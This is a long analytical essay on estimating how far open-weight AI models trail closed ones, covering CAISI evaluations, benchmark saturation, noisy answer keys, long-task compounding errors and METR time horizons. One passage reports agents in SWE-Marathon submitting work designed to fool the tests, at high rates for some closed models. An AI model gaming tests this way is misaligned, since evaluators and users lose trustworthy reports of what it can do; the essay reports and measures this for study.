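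Private tests may simply measure different skills, or harder versions of the same skill. Porting a whole program is a different task from fixing one bug, and CAISI allowed twice as many tokens for it. A harder test can also widen the gap between two closed models. In October, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, replaced its benchmark with one that has larger tasks and stricter grading. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, so the gap between them grew from 7 points to 19. Cognition also found that open-weight models had a lot of room to improve on the new version.

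CAISI found some of the largest gaps on two public cybersecurity tests, CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, which complicates the idea that private tests reveal larger gaps because they are private. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. DeepSeek and Z.ai did not report scores on either test. CAISI's data fit two explanations. Developers may tune only to the tests they advertise, in which case an obscure public test works as well as a private one, or open-weight models may just be worse at cyberattacks.

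Faulty hosting may have widened the gap on private tests in *How far behind are open models*, but it can't explain much of the PortBench result. CAISI hosted both open-weight models itself with the developers' recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, and Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. These tests use short questions, so CAISI could still have missed a fault that appears only over a long series of commands.

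The evaluator's choices matter more. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% higher on the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends than without it, a bigger difference than that between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the same field. CAISI used that prompt, and for the coding tests it gave every model the same simple harness.

Brand and Lambert (2026) object to this in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They argue that developers train their models to work in richer harnesses such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and that a fair comparison would let each model use the harness that suits it, with prompts written for it. As evidence that simple set-ups understate what models can do, they cite the port of Bun, a large piece of software, to another programming language, which changed a million lines. They also point out that CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks, and scored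 ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

These criticisms show that CAISI's scores are uncertain, but not whether better methods would widen or narrow the gap. A richer harness would probably help GPT-5.5 as well. CAISI's scoring of ARC-AGI-2 also lowered closed models' results, giving Opus 4.6 63% when the official figure was about 69%. Of the two critics, Brand thinks the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones in real performance, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

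Inflated closed scores, the risk on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, could also produce a longer lag on private tests.

No published test cleanly separates these explanations. A good test would compare scores on a public benchmark that open-weight developers advertise with scores on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. One evaluator would run open-weight and closed models on both sets, each model in a suitable harness. If the open-weight models' scores dropped more on the new tasks, that would be strong evidence of tuning or contamination. MaxxBench, which uses altered coding tasks, comes closest, but GAIR's replication of it included no closed model.

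The cause matters less to someone who wants to know what a model can do on an unfamiliar task. V4 Pro solved 44% of PortBench whether or not DeepSeek tuned it to other tests. The cause matters more for forecasts, because a developer can stop tuning to benchmarks at once but may need many months to build a missing skill. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the gap is wider on real work than on its private tests, because well-funded closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

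### Who wants which answer

CAISI is part of the U.S. government, which has accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and a long lag supports its case that American models lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI finds with the roughly constant gap on Artificial Analysis' index. That index is independent of the U.S. government, but it relied heavily on agent and coding tests like those that developers advertise.

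CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before testing V4 Pro, so it could not drop the tests on which DeepSeek did well. The list itself could still have been biased. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test in abstract reasoning, so that one test of the nine carried a fifth of the weight. PortBench is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether its tasks suit American models. CAISI has promised a fuller description. It has not always found a long lag, and later put GLM-5.2 only four months behind in cybersecurity.

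Developers have stronger reasons to prefer a short lag. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, and the company was planning a second listing. Interconnects argues that Chinese laboratories need good benchmark results to attract attention and build a brand. Anthropic sells models that compete with those of the companies it accused of distillation. Brand, one of the critics, works at Prime Intellect, which makes software for training and evaluating models and has a hub for training environments.

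Outsiders can check some of CAISI's findings. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is public, and anyone with the hardware can download and run GLM-5.2. The model scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on that test.

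## Saturated tests

On four of the nine tests in its July assessment, CAISI found GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 nearly level. The table gives those results in percent.

| Test (number of questions) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (30) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
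| PUMaC 2024 (55) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 (58) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |

On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 is half a point (one question out of 198) ahead of Opus 4.8 and 1.5 points (three questions) behind Mythos Preview. The figures after the ± sign are standard errors, which estimate how much a score would typically change if the test had contained different questions of the same kind. A difference is usually considered reliable if it is at least about twice its standard error. The standard error of the difference between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is 2.7 points, nearly twice the difference itself. Only the widest gap in the GPQA Diamond row, between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, meets this threshold, and it barely does. On the three mathematics tests, every model scored 95% or more, and GLM-5.2 beat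 Mythos Preview on one of them.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score that any model reaches. They call it stagnated when the scores are alike but well below a ceiling, in which case better models' scores may differ again.

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then calculated an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the five models are indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That count depends heavily on their formula for the standard error, which uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself to stop very large tests from dominating. For CAISI's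 five models, GPQA Diamond gets an index of 0.75 with the square root and 0.02 with all 198 questions. Switching between the two barely changes which benchmarks rank as most saturated, but it moves about four in five of the benchmarks into a different category.

### Points and odds

In CAISI's May table, GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA Diamond and V4 Pro scored 90%. GPT-5.5's odds of a right answer were therefore 24 to 1 and V4 Pro's were 9 to 1, a ratio of 2.7. If that ratio held on a harder test where V4 Pro solved half the questions, GPT-5.5 would solve 73%, and its lead would be 23 points instead of 6.

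The next table shows the score gap that a fixed difference in ability, a tripling of the odds of a correct answer, produces on easier and easier tests. It assumes all questions in a test are equally hard. The last column gives the number of questions needed for the expected gap to count as reliable.

| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 27 |
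| 80% | 92.3% | 12.3 points | 59 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 116 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 points | 231 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points | about 1,150 |

PUMaC has 55 questions and SMT has 58, so they could show that one model has triple another's odds of answering correctly only if the weaker model scored about 80% or less. The weakest models in CAISI's table score 95%.

Saturated tests also shrink the gap between models' average scores. Across all nine benchmarks in the July table, Mythos Preview averages 84.5% and GLM-5.2 averages 70.6%, a gap of 14 points. Without GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests, the gap is 25 points. Fits based on Item Response Theory (IRT) are less affected because they work with odds.

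Saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, so it doesn't always hide a difference that matters. For someone who needs high-school competition problems solved, GLM-5.2 is as good as the best closed models, and the lag is zero. The tests mislead only when people use them to judge ability on harder work.

### Noise and wrong answer keys

OTIS-AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that would solve 95% of all such problems has a 21% chance of a perfect score on a single run, and one that would solve 98% has a 55% chance. The weaker model will score at least as high as the stronger one about 40% of the time.

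CAISI's margins on OTIS-AIME are consistent with running the test about seven times. Repetition averages out the luck of a single attempt, but every run uses the same 30 questions, so a model that always misses one loses 3.3 points every time. GPT-5.5's margin of ± 0.0 is misleading for a similar reason. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero whenever the score is 100%, but a model that would solve 90% of such problems has a 4% chance of getting all 30 right.

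Even when scores are converted to odds, the gap between two models can vary from test to test. On PortBench, Mythos Preview's odds of success were 5.6 times GLM-5.2's. The same ratio on GPQA Diamond would have put Mythos Preview at 98.4%, three standard errors above its actual score. The two models may differ less in science than in programming. Errors in GPQA Diamond's answer key could also limit the stronger model's score.

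If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores about 95%. Models that would score 96% and 99% on an error-free key score about 91% and 94%, and the ratio of their odds falls from 4.1 to 1.5. GPT-5.5's score of 95.5% suggests that GPQA Diamond's key is wrong on at most about 7% of questions, unless the model had memorised the key. Even an error rate of a few percent would shrink the measured gaps between the top models.

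Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, including wrong answers, contamination and ambiguous questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Those 40 were saturated more often than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the study doesn't show whether the problems caused the saturation.

The effect of answer-key errors on a combined score depends on the method. CAISI fits its model to individual questions, so a question that every model gets "wrong" counts as very difficult and has little effect on the ranking. Epoch AI fits average scores to a curve that rises to 100%, so points lost to answer-key errors count as lower ability. This lowers the strongest models' estimates most and makes the estimated gap too small.

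### Months near the ceiling

Saturation almost always makes the score gap too small, but it can make the lag in months either too long or too short. Suppose scores on a test follow Epoch AI's curve with the slope it estimates for WeirdML, and the closed frontier rises by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Closed models would then take 13 days to go from 50% to 51%, two and a half months to go from 95% to 96%, and four and a half months to go from 97% to 98%.

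If an open-weight model with an expected score of 97% on a 50-question test misses one more question than expected, it scores 95%. Its lag, measured from the day closed models first reached the same score, then grows by almost six months. Errors in the answer key make this worse, because scores then level off below 100% and closed models take even longer to gain the last few points before the plateau.

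A rule that accepts statistical ties instead understates the gap. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models' scores on GPQA Diamond are statistically indistinguishable. Such a rule would count GLM-5.2 as having caught up on the day of its release, even though it solved about half as much of PortBench as Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI's 5% rule also accepts ties, but it applies to the whole index, where harder tests can still separate the models.

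### Tests that are too hard

A very hard test has the same problem at the other end of the scale. If one model solves 1% of the questions, a model with three times its odds of success solves 2.9%.

Humanity's Last Exam was at first too hard to separate the leading models well. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which describes the exam, models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older knowledge test. The organisers of the new exam rejected questions that the models of the time could already answer, so every model started with a low score. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored only about 9%. Scale Labs, part of the company that helped to create the exam, warned that small differences in accuracy did not meaningfully separate the models. The tie between o1 and R1 was therefore weak evidence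 that DeepSeek had caught up. Scores spread out as later models improved, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3.

Some questions can be too hard even when the test as a whole is not. Questions that every model fails or every model solves don't help rank the models.

A test is most useful for ranking models while their scores are in the middle of its range, and that period can be short. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6 Astra全面解析* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's September launch, reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% to 99.9% in half a year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the model must work out. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, gives OpenAI's other results for the model, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. In CAISI's July tests, ExploitBench still separated the models widely. OpenAI's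 set-up may have differed from CAISI's, so the September score is not strictly comparable with the July ones.

Once a closed model scores 100% on a test, the best closed score can't rise, so the gap between closed and open-weight models can only stay the same or shrink, even if closed models are improving quickly on harder tasks. Charts of old benchmarks therefore tend to show open-weight models catching up.

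### Getting more out of easy questions

Two papers from late 2026 look for ways to tell models apart on questions that nearly all of them can answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares how models solved a question instead of whether they did. The researchers gave a language-model judge two correct solutions to the same question and asked which came from the more capable model. They used older models of known ability to convert the judge's preferences into a capability estimate. They compared this estimate with each model's ability as measured with IRT on harder questions that the judge had not seen.

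Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judge's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26. The comparison method, which gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, had an error of 1.37. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The method also underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, in early 2025, by 2 to 3 units on the paper's scale. By comparison, the best open-weight models gained less than 1 unit in coding in the half-year to mid-2026.

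The paper gives no estimate of the open-closed gap. All 16 models in the main experiment were open-weight, because closed developers usually hide their models' reasoning. A separate test covered six closed models, on coding only and with reasoning hidden for every model, and the judge beat the comparison method on all six. But results are much less accurate when the reasoning is hidden. In the main experiment, hiding it raised the squared error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8 units. The best open-weight model improved by roughly that much between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so an estimate of the gap made this way could be off by about six months.

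The judges may also reward the wrong things. In the paper's worked example, the judge preferred GLM-5.2's solution to a physics question over gpt-oss-20b's because it contained an explicit derivation, but the judge missed a mistake in that derivation. GLM-5.2 was the stronger model, but a developer could train a model to write longer derivations.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model answers easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four tries. The five models passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

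The strict rule separates the models because small error rates compound. If every answer were independently right 98% of the time, a model would get 16 in a row 72% of the time. At 96%, it would do so 52% of the time, so a gap of 2 points would become one of 20. The actual scores are higher, which means a model's errors cluster in certain families, but the range still widened from 2 points to 12. Noise remains a problem because Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, puts the number of families at 136, which gives a score of 86% a standard error of about 3 points.

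This exam does not show how large the open-closed gap is either. The 12 models in its main comparison come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none from the Chinese laboratories that make most of the leading open-weight models. The choice of questions would also complicate a comparison with open-weight models. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models, all from the same three companies, got it wrong in four tries. The questions were therefore not selected for the weak spots of models outside that panel. An open-weight model could score better than it deserves relative to the five, which would make the gap look too small. Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers also screened questions against existing models, may have a similar bias.

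### Replacing old tests

The simplest remedy is to drop a saturated test, as Artificial Analysis did with GPQA Diamond, and use a harder one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) mentions a hard subset of the physics test CritPt and work on harder tasks for a new robotics benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regularly changed questions, and rules set in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark. They found no sign that keeping a test private delays saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

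Replacing a saturated test puts scores from different years on different scales. If a closed model led by 10 points on the old test and leads by 20 on the new one, the gap may have grown, or the new test may just spread scores out more. SemiAnalysis accepts this drawback when it picks new tests for each era. Running the new tests on old models does not fully solve the problem, because the old models score near zero, as happened when yaroslavvb applied a 2026 index to models from 2023.

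CAISI keeps old tests in its calculations. Its overall fit for GLM-5.2 uses 15 benchmarks, nine of which appear in its results table. The other six are "historical" benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which put older and newer models on the same scale.

The models that took both the old and new tests link the two sets of scores, and the link is unreliable if those models nearly saturated the old tests. Suppose they all scored about 95% on an old test of 200 questions. The standard error is 1.5 points, so the true odds of a correct answer could easily be anywhere from 14 to 1 to 28 to 1. On CAISI's scale that is a range of about 115 points, a quarter of GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro. An error in the link would shift every older model relative to every newer one and distort any trend in the gap that spans both groups. To avoid this, evaluators have to run the new test while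 the old one still separates the models.

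## Long tasks and agent work that the usual tests miss

Long tasks can reveal differences between models that score the same on short ones, because each extra step is another chance to fail. Most public benchmarks use short tasks. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Marathon* that even on Terminal-Bench, one of the hardest benchmarks, the best agents finish most tasks within an hour. If open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer, short benchmarks will understate the gap.

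### How small differences add up

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability p^n. It completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if p is 99%, but only 13% of the time if p is 98%.

| Steps in the task | Model with 99% per step | Model with 98% per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
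| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 15 points |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 points |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | 5 points |

Converting scores to odds does not remove the effect. The better model's odds of success are twice the other's on one step but 3.8 times the other's on the 100-step task. On CAISI's scale, its lead grows from about 120 points to 230.

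The gap in scores is widest at about 69 steps and then shrinks, because both models fail nearly all the longer tasks. *AgentFloor* (2026) compares small open-weight models with GPT-5 on tasks that require calling software tools. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B stayed within 9 points of GPT-5 on the shorter tasks but did worse on the longest ones, where the agent had to respect a set of constraints over 8 to 12 tool calls. *AgentFloor* concludes that long planning is the one area where the closed model leads. But GPT-5 passed only 10% of those tasks, and a smaller open-weight model, Ministral 3 8B, passed 16%, so the scores are too low to be a good basis for ranking the models.

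### When steps depend on each other

The formula assumes that agents never recover from a mistake, but they often do. Suppose the 98% model fixes three-quarters of its mistakes. Then only 0.5% of its steps leave a lasting error, and it completes the 100-step task 61% of the time, compared with 37% for a 99% model that fixes none. Over a long task, checking one's own work can matter more than accuracy on each step. Desai and colleagues classified 526 failed attempts at very long programming tasks and found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of them.

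The formula also assumes that steps are independent, but an early mistake can make later steps harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of this. In ChainSWE, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each bug came with a correct copy of the project, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of a project, but at most 38% when they did the stages in one continuous run.

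A task can be long without its steps depending on each other. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred unrelated renamings with a database change that the programmer must carry through to every program that uses the database. The renamings are more work, but a mistake in one does not affect the others.

Peng and colleagues propose a measure that separates weakness at individual steps from failures that arise over long runs. An evaluator tests an agent on each stage of a task from a clean start, multiplies the success rates, and compares the product with the agent's success rate on the whole task. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about the long run has cut its success rate by a factor of four. They call the logarithm of this factor the horizon residual. Calculating it separately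 for open-weight and closed models would show whether open-weight models are weaker at each step or get worse over long runs. Short tests can detect only the weakness at each step.

In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowly beat Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE but fell far behind on Amazon's very long tasks. Compounding errors alone don't seem to explain this, because Kimi would have stayed ahead at every length if the long tasks were only longer chains of DeepSWE-like work. Kimi may lose track during long runs, its DeepSWE score may overstate its skill, or Amazon's tasks may need different abilities.

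### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and the point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that it works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

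A ratio of two horizons converts into months through the time that the closed frontier takes to double its horizon:

months behind = doubling time × log₂(closed horizon / open-weight horizon).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an open-weight model with a quarter of the frontier's horizon is two doublings, or about 7 months, behind, and one with a tenth of the horizon is about 12 months behind. In the earlier example, halving the error rate from 2% to 1% doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, from about 34 to 69. If the time a human needs grows in proportion to the number of steps, that improvement is equivalent to about 3.6 months of progress.

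This gap is measured backward in time, so the doubling time has to come from the period when closed models passed through those horizons. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months (METR, 2026). At that rate, an open-weight model with a quarter of the frontier's horizon would be about 14 months behind.

METR gave Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025 and the last open-weight model with a published time horizon, a horizon of roughly one hour. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month. That is 4.8 times as long, or about 2.3 doublings, which implies a lag of 8 months at the current doubling time and 9 months at the four-month doubling time that scaling01 uses. Release dates also point to a lag of about eight months, since Kinniment and colleagues put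 the frontier at about an hour in March 2025. METR had found a similar lag in an earlier evaluation, in which DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024.

Time horizons for individual models are very uncertain. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate, or more than four months of progress. METR also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the human times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error in the human times would shift the open-weight and closed models' horizons the same way, so most of it cancels out of the ratio, but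 luck in one model's runs does not cancel out.

The same ratio between two time horizons can also represent different steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters mostly for older and smaller models, because the leading ones are far past 30 minutes.

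### Models missing from the chart

In August 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking was still the newest open-weight model on METR's list. The list had no horizon for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or for some closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR says its capacity is limited and warns against treating the list as a complete record. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. For an open-weight model, METR must also find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and does not keep the private tasks.

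Leaving out recent open-weight models can make the gap look far too large. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. The longest is 27 times Kimi K2 Thinking's one hour, or 4.8 doublings, which implies a lag of 17 months. But Kimi K2 Thinking is a year old, and stronger open-weight models have come out since. The 27-hour figure also comes from newer, harder tasks, and the ratio is meaningful only if both horizons come from the same task set. On the older set, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

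New tasks are expensive to make. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

### Long software projects

SWE-Marathon tests agents on much longer projects than the usual benchmarks do. Its 20 tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, and include building a spreadsheet program and porting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, to another programming language. Desai and colleagues gave the agents between 2 and 10 hours, depending on the task. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts per task. The open-weight models were Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7. The 1,300 attempts used an average of 27 million tokens each, and no combination passed more than 30% of the time.

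The study's data on repetition allow a partial comparison between open-weight and closed models. Agents sometimes issue the same command many times in a row, once 877 times. Desai and colleagues grouped attempts by their longest streak of repeated commands. In the group with the shortest streaks, Anthropic's Claude Code passed 41.9% of the time, Google's Gemini CLI 10.7%, and Moonshot's Kimi Code, running the open-weight Kimi K2.6, 10.3%. The open-weight model was far behind Anthropic's models but about level with Google's. In the group with the longest streaks, the rates fell to 3.2% for Claude Code and zero for the other two.

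Smaller context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in at once, may put some open-weight models at a disadvantage. The window was about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7, and a million for DeepSeek V4 Pro and most of the closed models. When the window fills up, the harness has to replace earlier work with a summary. In the simple harness that most of the models shared, none of the 71 attempts with a summary passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may not have caused the failures, since an agent that is stuck also tends to run longer.

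Some features of long tests make open-weight models look worse than they are. In SWE-Marathon, 31% of the classified failures came from running out of time, and a fixed limit in hours penalises a model whose host is slow. The agents also did not know the limit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, found that changing the time limit can change how much an agent does even if the agent never reaches it, and that this effect differs between models. The measured gap can therefore depend on the limit the evaluator picks.

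Cheating can also widen the measured gap if a benchmark's defences are weak. In 10.2% of the SWE-Marathon attempts, the agent submitted work designed to fool the tests. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and zero for MiniMax M2.7. SWE-Marathon's defences caught every case that the audit identified. With weaker defences, cheating would have raised the scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini, both closed models, more than that of the open-weight MiniMax.

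Results on long programming tasks conflict. DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE, but AI Beat (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 74.4% on FrontierSWE, a set of tasks lasting several hours, against 72.6% for GPT-5.5. The site does not say who ran the test, and FrontierSWE has only 17 tasks, so the difference is about a third of one task. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, scaling01 places Kimi K3 alongside Claude Fable 5 at the frontier.

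Long tests have few tasks because each one is expensive to build and run. Epoch AI's MirrorCode has 24. A single attempt at a SWE-Marathon task can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full round of testing tens of thousands. Even with 100 attempts each, a model that passes 25% of the time is not reliably ahead of one that passes 15%. The standard error of the difference would be about 5.6 points if every attempt were independent, but it is larger in practice because the attempts repeat the same 20 tasks.

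### Office work

Kimi K3 came close to the best closed model on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects. Agents work through large collections of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has a rating of 1,543, against 1,574 for Claude Fable 5, 1,501 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,347 for Claude Opus 4.8. On the usual chess rating scale, Fable 5's 31-point lead over Kimi K3 means winning about 54% of comparisons. Kimi K2.6, about three months older, had scored 816.

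By these ratings, Kimi K3 trailed only a closed model that was 37 days older, so private tests of long tasks do not always show a long lag. Moonshot had not yet published the weights when the results came out, and Artificial Analysis ran the model on Moonshot's own service, so Moonshot could have seen the tasks.

| AA-Briefcase, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
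| Overall rating | 1,543 | 1,574 | 1,501 |
| Share of required points met | 51% | 56% | 41.8% |
| Turns per task | 83 | 67 | 50 |

Kimi K3 took 56 minutes per task on average, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, partly because Moonshot's service was slow. It produced 120,000 tokens per task, almost three times as many as Kimi K2.6, and at $10.57 a task it cost more to run than Opus 4.8. A score for quality alone does not reflect these differences. scaling01 notes that none of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's launch results measured token efficiency, and thinks the gap is larger than the scores suggest, partly for that reason.

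### Test scores and daily use

SemiAnalysis' staff prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work despite Kimi's strong composite score because, they say, Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the coding agent Claude Code, and benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work. The long waits for Kimi K3 on office tasks could be another reason, since a person who works with an agent all day notices them even if the finished work is equally good.

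The preference of one firm's staff is weak evidence of a gap between the models themselves. SemiAnalysis found a similar mismatch between two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same composite but was not better to use, which the firm attributes to OpenAI's cruder harness at the time. Users who compare Kimi K3 in one product with Fable 5 in another are judging the products as well as the models.

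Other user data favour Kimi K3. On WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that models build, it led every other model in July, including Fable 5. Building one page is a short task, though, so the votes are weak evidence of how a model handles a project lasting days.

SemiAnalysis reports that the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. That is a sign of heavy demand, but models that use more tokens per task, as Kimi K3 does, raise the token count without doing more work.

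Public enthusiasm can also be misleading. Franzen reported allegations of a scandal over paid influencers around the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Reliability may explain some of the difference between scores and impressions. On tasks that take a person about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Another model could reach the same average by succeeding half the time on every task, but it would be very different to work with because users would have to check everything it produced. *AutoLab* (2026), which tests models on long research tasks in a single harness, finds that capability and consistency across attempts are related but distinct.

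Data from companies' own use suggest that benchmarks overstate how long a task agents can handle, even for closed models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work with time horizons estimated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If benchmarks overstate open-weight models' horizons by the same factor, the ratio between open and closed models' horizons is unaffected. If tuning towards benchmarks inflates open-weight models' horizons more, the real lag is longer than the one estimated from that ratio.

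Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. At that slower rate, each halving of an open-weight model's horizon would represent more than 3.6 months of progress in real work.

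## Models held back, and models tested below their best

Developers of closed models keep their strongest models to themselves for weeks or months, so comparisons using public models make the gap look too small. Open-weight models are often tested with faulty hosting, a poorly chosen prompt or a generic harness, which makes the gap look too large.

### The dates of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that early signs during training worried the company. So, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It did not release the model to the public because the skills that help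 defenders find flaws would also help attackers exploit them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9. It describes Fable 5 as one of two configurations of a new model (Anthropic, 2026), so the public never got Mythos Preview itself. scaling01 guesses that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, and estimates that the two are about one ECI point apart.

The lag varies by months depending on which of these dates it is measured from. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and its weights came out on November 4. The table shows the time from each possible starting date to November 4, assuming that Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are equally capable.

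| Starting date | Event | Time until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| About February 15 | Training ended, on SemiAnalysis' assumption | 262 days (8.6 months) |
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff began using an early version | 253 days (8.3 months) |
| April 7 | Selected partners got access | 211 days (6.9 months) |
| June 9 | The public got Fable 5 | 148 days (4.9 months) |

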